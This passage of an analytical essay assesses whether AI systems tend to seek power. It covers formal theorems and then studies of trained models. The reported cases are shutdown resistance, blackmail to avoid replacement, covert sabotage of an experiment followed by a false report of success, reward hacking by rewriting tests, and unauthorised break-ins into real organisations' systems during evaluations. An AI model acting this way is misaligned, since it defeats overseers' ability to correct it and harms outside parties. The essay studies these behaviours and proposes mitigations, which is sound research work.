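This removes the unrealistic assumption about perfect planning, but the result is still a count of permutations. Krakovna and Kramar address this limitation in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They suppose that an agent has learned a goal chosen at random from all those that fit the rewards it received in training. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown when it faces the choice in an unfamiliar situation.

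This is a better reply to Thorstad. Training may determine how an agent values situations it has met without determining how it values new ones. Someone taught never to rob old ladies has learned something that also applies to blackmailing them, but a warehouse robot that has only moved boxes may have learned very little about shutdown. It is much more reasonable to permute only the values that training left undetermined than to permute all of them.

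However, the assumption of a random draw remains. It is doubtful because, as before, training may favour some of the goals that fit the data over others. Researchers have to test trained systems to find out how an AI generalises about shutdown.

### Gallow's random desires

Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random, and asks what we could then predict about an ideally rational AI. This AI, called Sia, gives each way the world might turn out a number for how much it likes that outcome. The expected number is the same for every world, numbers above and below that average are equally likely, and we learn nothing about how much Sia likes one world from how much it likes another.

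When Sia has two courses of action and no later choices to consider, its desires are equally likely to favour either one, even if one involves taking over the planet. With n courses of action, Sia has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing any particular one, provided the worlds are described in enough detail to include what Sia does. With three options, each has at least a 25% chance.

Gallow does find three biases.

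**Leaving less to chance.** If Sia's desires follow a normal distribution, it is more likely to choose actions with predictable results. Suppose one action is certain to lead to one world, and each of two others is a coin toss between two further worlds. The expected utility of a coin toss is the average of two worlds' utilities, so it is usually closer to the middle, while a certain result is more often very good or very bad. The certain option is the best of the three about 37% of the time, and each coin toss about 32%.

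**Keeping the same desires.** Suppose Sia will choose between prizes a and b tomorrow, and could change its desires today so that it will certainly take a. If it keeps its desires, it can have whichever prize it now prefers, so it compares the better of those two worlds with the one in which it changes its desires and gets a. If the values of all three worlds come from the same distribution, Sia will keep its desires two times out of three.

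**Having more choices later.** Suppose ten prizes become available, one per day, and the game ends as soon as Sia takes one. If all ten values come from the same distribution, the first prize is the best with probability 1/10, so Sia will wait with probability 9/10. The AI stayed on in the three-room example for the same reason.

Two of these biases seem to support familiar worries, but Gallow doubts that the support is strong. Humans might threaten Sia's desires, which would give it a reason to get rid of them, but they might also help it get what it wants. Other agents tend to force decisions on each other, so a future without people could contain fewer choices. A bias can also make an action more likely while leaving it unlikely. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but 500,000,000 is still an unlikely answer.

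Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or improving one's own thinking. The results of improving one's own thinking are hard to predict, so the bias against leaving things to chance may even discourage it.

To separate survival from having more choices, Gallow imagines a game of Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or it can pull the trigger, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing leads to many more possible choices, so a random Sia is more likely to play. More generally, it tends to favour options that might bring more choices, even when they might kill it.

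### Tarsney's four kinds of power

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) also assumes random goals but reaches a more favourable conclusion. The agent moves through a decision tree of choices and chance events to one of at least three outcomes. Each plan gives it a lottery, meaning a probability for each outcome, and the agent is more powerful when it can choose from a larger set of lotteries.

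Tarsney makes weaker assumptions than Gallow about how the agent's utility function is randomly chosen. Swapping the utilities of outcomes must not change the probabilities, no range of utility functions can have zero probability in advance, and the agent must not be indifferent between all outcomes. The utilities of different outcomes may otherwise depend on each other. A result counts only if it holds for every distribution that meets these conditions.

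There is more than one way for a set of lotteries to be larger than another, and Tarsney examines four.

| Kind of power | What the more powerful position offers | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the other position offers, and at least one more | Is more likely to choose it |
| Interiority | Every lottery the other position offers, plus every small change to any of them | Chooses it with probability 1 |
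| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, after swapping some outcomes | Is at least as likely to choose it |
| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, after swapping some outcomes | Is more likely to choose it |

Under inclusion, the more powerful position offers every option the other does, so an agent never loses by choosing it. It also offers an extra lottery, which is the best one for some utility functions, and there is a positive probability that the agent has one of these. For other functions the extra lottery is useless and the agent picks between the positions at random, so it isn't certain to seek power.

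Interiority removes the ties. Suppose the weaker position gives each of three outcomes a probability of 1/3, and the stronger one also lets the agent move up to 10 percentage points from any outcome to any other. Unless the agent is indifferent between all three, it can gain by moving probability from its worst outcome to its best. If it values the outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0, the stronger position raises its expected utility from 0.5 to 0.6. It would therefore give up the weaker position for a gamble that led to the worst outcome with a probability of just under 1/6 and to the stronger position otherwise.

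Inclusion and interiority are very demanding, because real choices nearly always close off some possibilities. Permutations allow more comparisons, as they did for Turner and colleagues, but they give weaker predictions. Tarsney shows this with a choice between going up and going down:

| Option | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
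| Down, second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Going down offers two lotteries, while going up offers only one. If we swap outcomes 1 and 2, the upper lottery becomes the first of the lower ones, so going down gives more power under permuted inclusion. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 will go up, and one that prefers outcome 2 will go down. Each preference is equally likely, so the extra option doesn't make the agent more likely to go down.

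Gallow objected that some definitions of power make it trivially useful. If power means being able to pursue your ends at no cost, it is useful in the same way that free birthday candles are. Tarsney admits that the results for inclusion and interiority are elementary but thinks they are informative, just as economists learn from studying infinitely repeated games although nobody plays one.

### Why the two disagree about survival

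Tarsney treats survival as a gain in power. A destroyed agent can no longer act, so it faces a single lottery over what happens next. If it survived, it could get the same lottery by doing nothing, and it could usually get others as well.

This argument needs two assumptions that Gallow doesn't make. The first is that the outcome is the same whether the agent is destroyed or survives and does nothing. Gallow counts the agent's own choices as part of the outcome, so the two outcomes differ, and random desires may rank either above the other. The second assumption is that survival gives the agent further options. In the game of roulette, the safe choice leaves Sia alive but with no further choices to make.

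Suppose the AI with three rooms can also stay on and do nothing. Tarsney assumes that doing nothing is equivalent to being off. With uniform random rewards, one of the three rooms is best 3/4 of the time, and the AI stays on. In the other 1/4 of cases, it is indifferent between being off and doing nothing and stays on half the time, so it stays on 7/8 of the time overall. Gallow assumes that doing nothing is a fifth destination with its own value, so the AI stays on 4/5 of the time. The two results are close because staying on leads to four further options.

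Now suppose the AI has no rooms to choose from and can't stay idle, so staying on means doing one fixed job for ever. Under Gallow's assumptions, there is an even chance that it prefers to be off. Tarsney's argument for survival doesn't apply, because the AI can no longer stay on and produce the same results as if it were off.

The same assumptions explain why Tarsney and Gallow differ about information. Tarsney points out that free information never reduces what an agent can do, because the agent can ignore it. But Gallow allows for an agent that would prefer not to know what the future holds, and for that agent, ignoring the information isn't the same as never having received it.

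Tarsney's way of describing outcomes suits a paperclip maximiser better, since the maximiser cares about the number of paperclips and not about whether it was on while they were made. An AI trained on human judgements might well care about its own actions and be averse, for example, to resisting its operators. Tarsney grants that such an aversion could stop an agent from seeking power. But if we knew nothing about the agent's preferences, we would have no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it.

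### Options that power cannot rank

Tarsney proves that no single measure of power that can compare any two positions can predict the choices of random agents. Suppose there are ten outcomes and the agent must choose between two positions. In the first, it can rule out one outcome, and the other nine become equally likely. In the second, it can give one outcome a probability of 3/12, leaving the others with 1/12 each.

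| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0 and the rest 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and the rest 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please will choose a position that protects it from the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please will choose a position that gives it a better chance of the one good outcome. Even if we know nothing about which outcomes agents like, a random population could consist of nearly all one kind or nearly all the other. Any measure that ranks one position above the other will therefore be wrong about one of these populations.

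So even someone who accepts the assumption that an AI's goals are random has to know something about how it gets them. An AI content with most futures might give up a lot to prevent a disaster but little for anything else, while one that cares only about a single rare achievement would accept great risks to bring it about.

### When absolute power is within reach

These comparisons become easier when one of the options is close to absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. With absolute power, the agents that are easy to please and hard to please would both get exactly what they want. No other position can have a higher expected utility for any agent, and most have a lower one. Nobody is likely to have absolute power in practice, but small changes in what an agent can do change its expected utility only slightly, so nearly absolute power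 is nearly as attractive.

The theorems' usefulness for prediction depends on what the future looks like. In a world with many strong competitors, even the most powerful AI could not get close to absolute power, and trying to gain more power might require great sacrifices. Tarsney thinks the theorems would then be relatively uninformative. If a superhuman AI had a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, most randomly drawn goals would favour trying, unless the AI already expected to do very well without it or the attempt required very large sacrifices.

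Power in this sense doesn't always come at someone else's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any toppings another suggests. They all have absolute power over the pizza, but only because they are all willing to give way. If people wanted one outcome and an AI could bring about any other with certainty, people would already have lost the power to prevent it.

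## Evidence from trained AI systems

Researchers have given trained AI systems opportunities to resist shutdown, take resources and cheat, and recorded what the systems did. Most of these systems are language models working as agents, which can read files, run commands and send messages as well as write answers. Some of the results are alarming, but a model that disables its off switch has not necessarily worked out that staying on would be useful.

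### What would count as evidence

To support the instrumental convergence thesis, a behaviour should help the agent reach its goal. It should appear with many different goals, because the thesis is about what they have in common. It should also stop when it no longer helps, so an agent should leave its off switch alone once its job is done.

Other explanations make different predictions.

| Why the model did it | What should make it stop |
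|---|---|
| It was a means to the assigned goal | Making it useless for that goal |
| The model misread its instructions | Clearer instructions |
| The model was imitating stories about AI | A less dramatic setting, or training on different stories |
| The model made a plain mistake | Pointing out the mistake |

More than one of these can be true at once. For example, a model may misread its instructions and then take sensible steps toward the wrong goal.

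### Reward hacking

The oldest evidence is about the second premise, that an AI's objective will misstate what people value. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored more than human players usually did. The example is old, and the program could only play this game.

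Language models hack their rewards in more varied ways. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts these by what the model exploits. A model may write long or flattering answers because raters tend to like them. If a checker looks only at the final answer, the model may guess and then invent the reasoning. It may learn the blind spots of an AI judge. A coding agent may rewrite the tests so that its code passes.

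Rewriting the tests comes closest to instrumental convergence, because control over the scoring would help with almost any scored task. Wang and colleagues also point to recent evidence that a model that learns harmless-looking shortcuts can go on to deceive people or game oversight elsewhere. Anthropic said in September 2026 that reward hacking during reinforcement learning gets harder to reduce as models advance.

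All this is good evidence that developers reward the wrong things and that training produces models that exploit these mistakes. It is weaker evidence about the trained model's goals. A model that rewrites tests may have a lasting goal of scoring well, or it may only have learned to rewrite tests as a way to finish coding tasks. Counts of known hacks are also a poor guide to more capable systems, which may find hacks that nobody notices.

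### Palisade's shutdown tests

In 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether models would let themselves be switched off in the middle of a task. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) calls it the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance so far. The researchers asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned each model that requesting the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

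The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to comply even if this interfered with its task, but only 2% of the time when the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

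Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspected that the models were unsure which instruction mattered more. The team strengthened the request to comply and explained that the models could do so by continuing to ask for the next task. Thorstad reports that this eliminated resistance in all three models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini. The resistance didn't return when the team told the models that they would be wiped and replaced with a more capable system. The team didn't test Grok 4, so it's unknown whether the same wording would have worked on it.

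In another version of the test, the shutdown order arrived only after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models complied every time.

These results count heavily against the idea that the models valued survival for its own sake, but less against the instrumental explanation. A model that resists while it has work left and complies when it has finished is treating its survival as a means to the work, much as Omohundro's chess robot would. Clear instructions change the model's goal, so they should also change the means it chooses. But Gemini's written reasoning often suggested that the shutdown notice might be part of the puzzle, which would give it a reason to bypass the shutdown that it would not have in ordinary work.

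Thorstad adds that nobody would have been harmed if the models had stayed on, that this was one study of one task, and that most of the stubborn resistance came from one model. The tests also can't show how the kind of system the argument is about would behave. Clear instructions worked because these models give instructions a lot of weight, whereas a maximiser of a simple objective would give them none unless obeying helped it achieve that objective.

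### Blackmail without a goal conflict

In June 2025, Anthropic published a study of what it called agentic misalignment, in which models from several companies took harmful actions in fictional workplaces. In the best-known scenario, which Thorstad summarises, Claude 4 could infer from a company's emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut Claude down at 5 p.m. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

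Blackmail looks like a clear case of instrumental reasoning when the model has a goal that its replacement would abandon. The researchers therefore also ran a version without this conflict, in which they gave the model no explicit goal and wrote in the emails that the replacement would have exactly the same goals as the current system. Most models still resorted to blackmail.

An agent that cared only about the company's aims would have had little reason to do this, since a better system was about to take over the same work. The behaviour fails the third test because it continued when it no longer seemed to help. Some models produced text doubting that the replacement had the same goals, which would be a reason for the behaviour. Others produced only the assertion that self-preservation was critical. The researchers suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and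 suspicion of the set-up.

### The fiction explanation

Anthropic's researchers later came to favour another explanation, described in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). They think Claude 4 treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story. Before a language model learns to be an assistant, it learns to predict an enormous amount of text, including science fiction in which machines turn on their makers. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations and did not cover agents with tools. The researchers believe that in an unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on how AIs behave in such stories.

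In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training models on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well reduced misbehaviour, even though the stories weren't about blackmail or similar temptations. A larger set of such stories, combined with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

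Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted temptations like those in the tests reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also included good reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. The researchers got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which the human user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice.

According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero for misbehaviour on the agentic misalignment evaluation. That is a large improvement, but a zero on one evaluation may not mean that a model behaves well in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored close to zero after training on scenarios similar to those in the evaluation, but still misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike them.

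The evidence suggests the fiction explanation but doesn't rule out an instrumental one. A model's name makes no difference to whether blackmail would keep it running, so instrumental reasoning alone can't easily explain the name's effect. But safety training may have taught the model restraint only when it plays Claude. The name would then affect whether the model holds back, while its reason for considering blackmail could still be instrumental. The stories have the same weakness as evidence, because a model that learns to value honesty from them will blackmail less, whatever made it blackmail before.

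A related claim is that people exaggerate what the models do. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that stories about AI developing a will to survive reveal more about us than about language models. It opens with the historian Yuval Noah Harari's account of GPT-4 hiring a person to solve a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep out robots, and falsely claiming to be visually impaired. The article calls this account "wildly misleading". That is a good reason to check the transcripts before repeating a story, but exaggeration doesn't explain the blackmail, which Anthropic's own researchers observed many times.

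Researchers need to vary the story and the usefulness of the harmful act separately to tell whether a model is imitating fiction or acting instrumentally. If the story stays the same but the act becomes useless, instrumental behaviour should stop and imitation should continue. Making the story less dramatic while keeping the act useful should reduce only imitation. The blackmail study comes closest to the first test, and its result favours imitation or confusion. A more recent experiment on office work favours the instrumental explanation.

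### Shortcuts in ordinary work

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven realistic jobs, such as keeping a cloud service running on a limited budget or finishing an analysis before a machine goes out of service. Each job had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as taking another team's credits or tampering with shutdown controls. There were eight versions of each job, and each model attempted every version three times, making 1,680 runs in all.

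Models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The differences between versions are more informative than the total.

| Change to the job | Effect on the rate of shortcuts |
|---|---|
| The official route no longer works | Up 15.7 percentage points |
| The rules permit the shortcut | Up 6.2 points |
| The rules are vague | Up 4.8 points |
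| Success is critical | No change |
| The shortcut is permitted but useless, compared with permitted and useful | Down 7.6 points |

Adding an existential threat to the version with critical stakes also made almost no difference, but making the shortcut useless cut the rate from about 8% to below 1%. So the models responded to whether the shortcut was useful and hardly at all to how dramatic the situation was, as the instrumental explanation predicts.

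In one version of the budget job, safe measures left the service 500 credits short, and there was no official way to get more. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that finance would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the 86 runs and judged that 83 contained a shortcut aimed at completing the task. In 74 of these, the model had tried the official route first.

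The results only partly meet the test of varying the goal. The shortcuts appeared in different kinds of work, but three of the seven jobs produced 85% of them. Even with the official route blocked, models took the shortcut in only 37 of 210 runs, and the researchers found no sign of coherent planning against the users. The jobs were also short and cut off from the outside world, so they can't show whether a system that works for months, and has found that money and access help with everything it does, would start gathering them in advance.

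*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes looking for self-preservation in logically inconsistent decisions. For example, a model might apply a stricter standard to its own replacement than to another system's. Such a bias could exist without serving any assigned goal, so finding it would be evidence of something like a preference for survival but not, by itself, of instrumental reasoning.

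### Whether more reinforcement learning makes it worse

If training on results pushes a system towards maximising, it might also make instrumental behaviour more common. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) examines whether language models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks in six categories, including shutdown evasion, self-replication and hiding unwanted behaviour. Another model judges whether each response shows the behaviour being tested.

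In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) used the benchmark to follow one model through its training. They chose OLMo-3-7B-Think because its developers had released copies from many stages. The developers trained it first on example answers, then on preferences between answers, and finally with reinforcement learning on problems that a computer can check, such as maths and code.

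| Stage of training | Responses that showed instrumental behaviour |
|---|---|
| After learning from examples | 25.0% |
| After learning from preferences | 38.2% |
| Early in reinforcement learning (step 200) | 46.1% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 11.8% |

A larger model from the same family fell from 35.5% after learning from examples to 22.4% at the end of training. In this family, more reinforcement learning did not steadily increase the behaviour, and the final models showed less of it than they had before.

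The measurements are rough, as a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 69% of responses on average, and on 55% at the peak. Some of the tasks also encourage the behaviour they test for. In one, the model must describe how it would handle climate sceptics at a conference, including any steps "that humans may not immediately notice". A model may therefore describe something deceptive because it is following instructions. Its plans also have no effect outside the text.

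Alparslan and colleagues suggest that the type of training may explain the fall. Training on maths problems rewards correct answers, and acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown does not help a model find them. Training on long tasks with money, deadlines and other agents could have the opposite effect. The model may also have become less likely to write down reasoning about such goals without becoming less inclined to act on it.

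### Sabotage in newer models

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), by some of the researchers behind the 2025 blackmail study, returns to the subject with newer models. It describes a simulated AI laboratory where the tested model runs experiments. The team plans to remove another model's internal representations of introspection. The tested model's past messages contain an objection that this would take away the other model's ability to withdraw consent, but the project lead has overruled it.

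In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly made the experiment ineffective and reported that the experiment had completed successfully. It admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked direct questions. It interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs, 11 of them covertly. Among the other eleven models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly, in one run of 20. Open interference was much more common. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 delayed or changed the experiment in 13 runs and told the team.

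Gemini was choosing means to an end, but not the end its operators had assigned. It wrote that cancelling the job would alert people, who would just restart it, so it had to intervene subtly. This behaviour is closer to an AI protecting something it values from correction, which matters for the fifth premise, that people may find mistakes hard to fix. However, the researchers had written the earlier objections into the scenario, so Gemini may have been continuing a character they had started.

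Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and adjusted the scenario to elicit them from particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. They warn that a low failure rate for another model may only mean that nobody found the version of the scenario that would have made it fail. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini's output mentioned that it might be in a test, more often than any other model's. This is a growing problem for all such experiments, because a more capable model may recognise more of them as tests, and its good behaviour would then be weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

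### Break-ins during security tests

Simulations do not establish whether a model would do the same to real people. In 2026, some models harmed real organisations, though their developers did not intend it. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and published a detailed assessment.

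All four happened during exercises in which a model attacks a fictional company's computers to find a hidden piece of information. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. They also ran without the usual safeguards against hacking, which is standard for such tests.

Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious software package in PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and wait for its fictional target to install it. It spent most of its effort getting an account. It needed a phone number to open an email account, and at one point it looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, all probably security companies' scanners, and the model then entered one real company's database.

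The search for money is a good example of an instrumental goal. The exercise had nothing to do with money, and the model sought it only as one of a series of steps towards completing its task. By then it had also strayed far from that task. Anthropic found that its models had been reckless, pursuing a task even when this could do harm, and had reasoned in a biased way about whether the internet was real.

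There is strong evidence that Mythos 5's reasoning during the incident was biased. When researchers showed separate copies of the model the outputs from the incident one at a time, the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. When the researchers replayed the incident with stronger signs that it was real, the model acknowledged more often that the internet might be real, but it carried on at about the same rate. It abandoned the original route to publishing the package only when the transcript stated outright that the system it was using was live on the public internet.

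The other incidents had different causes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company, but assumed it had permission because the company's name nearly matched the fictional target's. In replays, more evidence that the company was real made no difference, but a clear note forbidding access stopped the attack, so the incident looks more like the result of a misread instruction.

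An internal research model began attacking its target's neighbours after the target shut down automatically. In replays from the moment it lost its target, the model always gave up within four turns if its instructions let it end the task without penalty. In a separate case, an early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the test software kept the task running, and the model then broke into other people's machines. These cases suggest that some of the danger came from giving a persistent agent an impossible task and no acceptable way to stop.

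The models did not behave much like ideal maximisers. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 to attack only the systems named in its task, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if the reminder had come three turns earlier. If an agent had a stable objective, its behaviour would not depend on how recently it had read a rule. Anthropic describes the models as continuing partly because they had already started.

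Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no attempts to evade oversight and no coordination between models, so the incidents are not evidence of self-preservation or a secret plan. They do support part of the fourth premise, because an agent with an ordinary, limited task pursued useful means far enough to harm outsiders. They can't show how often this would happen in other work, since the models were told to hack something, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Anthropic was also judging its own products, although it has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluation group, wide access to investigate.

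Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which Mythos 5 also took a series of unauthorised actions. In this test, the UK AI Security Institute had given the model internet access deliberately, not by accident.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise to test newer models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The two newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. A more capable model should be better at telling a replica from the real internet. It might then avoid harmful actions whenever real people are at risk, or it might only get better at recognising tests. Its score in a replica could be the same in both cases.

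## Keeping a simple objective but limiting its pursuit

The planner who ignored woodland improved the district until the three shares of land were equal, and did harm only by continuing past that point. Cross and colleagues see their results on fragile values as a reason to build AI that optimises less hard. If that works, people could keep a simple, imperfect objective and limit how far the AI pursues it.

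### Stopping at "good enough"

A satisficer accepts any option that meets a threshold. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) gives the example of an agent whose threshold is an expected total of at least nine paperclips. The agent meets this threshold once it is 90% sure that it has made ten.

A satisficer's threshold rules out plans that achieve too little, but it sets no upper limit. Making ten paperclips on a workbench meets the threshold, and so does turning the Earth into paperclip factories. Which plan the agent picks depends on how it searches for plans, which the definition of satisficing doesn't specify.

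Armstrong argues that the extreme plan may be the easiest for a satisficer to find. A maximiser does at least as well as a satisficer by the satisficer's own utility function. A satisficer that can rewrite itself can therefore meet its target by becoming a maximiser, which may take less work than devising a detailed plan.

A commenter on the post describes a case where this is the only plan that works. Sally the satisficer has a target of 9 paperclips and enters a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she turns them down. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5, below her target. As a maximiser she would hold out for 10, which raises the expected total to 9. She therefore rewrites herself as a maximiser before the toss. Another commenter replies that she could get the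 same result by choosing a whole strategy in advance, but then she is already behaving like a maximiser.

We could instead cap the utility function so that paperclips after the ninth add no utility, which removes some strange behaviour. For example, Armstrong's satisficer would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips because the expected total is 10, but an agent with capped utility would value that gamble at almost nothing.

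That agent is still a maximiser, and it can never be completely sure that it has nine paperclips. If the only other possibility is that it has none, going from 99% to 99.9% certainty raises its expected utility from 8.91 to 8.99. It therefore has a reason to keep counting the paperclips and to guard them.

Even so, a cap makes seizing power much less attractive. The π machine attacked people because success would bring it a thousand times as many digits. If its utility stopped rising at the number of digits it could calculate by cooperating, it would attack only if doing so made it more certain to reach that number. It probably wouldn't attack while people could still fight back.

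### Drawing at random from the better actions

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more exact rule, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. An agent that follows this rule, called a quantilizer, starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability that some trusted source, such as a careful person, would take each action. It ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the best ones until their base probabilities add up to a chosen fraction q. It then draws one of these at random, in proportion to its base probability. With q = 1 it imitates the source, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser over the actions the source might take.

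Let D(a) be the base probability of action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. The quantilizer discards all but a fraction q of the base distribution and scales up the rest to fill the gap, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

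Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a)

So the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, even if nobody knows what the harms are.

Suppose one in a million of the plans a human trader might choose would crash the stock market, and that these plans are the most profitable. A maximiser told to make money would choose one of them. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would do so at most one time in 100,000. Taylor also shows that no other rule with the same guarantee has higher expected utility.

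MIRI notes that this may also deal with Armstrong's objection. Building a maximiser is a good way to satisfice, but if people would hardly ever build one, a quantilizer will hardly ever build one either.

### What the bound costs and where it is weak

The same inequality also limits how likely good actions are. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that a system taking one sample from the behaviour of good people is very unlikely to take over the world, but equally unlikely to solve quantum chemistry. If one in a billion human plans would cure a disease, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 finds a cure at most once in 100 million attempts. To find one reliably, it would need a q of about one in a billion, and the bound would then allow a billion times the base distribution's harm.

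The protection this bound gives also depends on how often the base distribution produces unwanted behaviour. The post describes taking several samples from a generative model, such as a language model, and returning the best. With ten samples, this has the same bound as q = 0.1, because no answer can become more than ten times as likely. The models in the office-work experiment took shortcuts in about 5% of runs. If shortcuts score well, choosing the best of ten attempts could raise that to about 40%.

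Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee further. Suppose an agent places ten orders for chemicals, each harmless on its own, but one particular combination makes a poison. If the agent quantilizes each order separately with q = 0.1, that combination could become 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. The factor would stay at 10 if the harms of separate orders added up, but here the harm depends on the combination. The agent could instead quantilize the whole sequence at once, but then it would have to plan all ten orders together.

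Ordinary actions may also do great harm that equally great benefits cancel out on average. Suppose half of a person's possible actions have hidden effects worth +1,000 and the other half −1,000. The average effect is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might draw only from the bad half. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that if these hidden effects can be good or bad without limit, quantilizers have no guarantee and only pure imitation has one.

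Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards, but its proxy objective rewarded it for leaning forwards. An agent trained to maximise the proxy leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers imitated the highest-scoring of 3,835 attempts by people controlling the robot. They beat the maximiser on all three tasks. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better at hopping than an agent that imitated all the attempts, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than this kind of imitation on the other two tasks. This is decent evidence that quantilizing avoids the worst failures of a proxy, but weaker evidence that it is worth the trouble when imitation is available.

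There is also a practical problem for more capable systems. How to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a reply in a comment thread on Forethought's newsletter.

### Penalising side effects

Another approach is to let the agent maximise its objective, but subtract a penalty from its reward when it disrupts the world. Listing every kind of disruption would be as hard as listing everything people value. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) avoids the need for such a list with attainable utility preservation, a method that penalises an agent for changing its own ability to achieve other goals.

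The designers choose a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the highest discounted sum of rewards the agent could expect for goal i if it took action a in state s and pursued that goal from then on. Let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The agent's new reward is

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the original reward, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose two auxiliary goals are each worth 10 if the agent does nothing. Pushing a crate into a corner, where nobody can get it out, lowers their values to 6 and 9. The changes add up to 5, and dividing by 20 gives 0.25. With λ at 0.67, the agent loses about 0.17 of reward, so it will walk round the crate if the detour reduces its reward by less than that.

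The hope is that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals rise and fall together. A robot that breaks the factory's equipment becomes worse at achieving almost every goal, including the one its designers should have given it. The penalty also covers gains in ability, because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes better at achieving almost every goal. The penalty is therefore a fairly direct attempt to discourage the kind of power described in the theorems on power-seeking.

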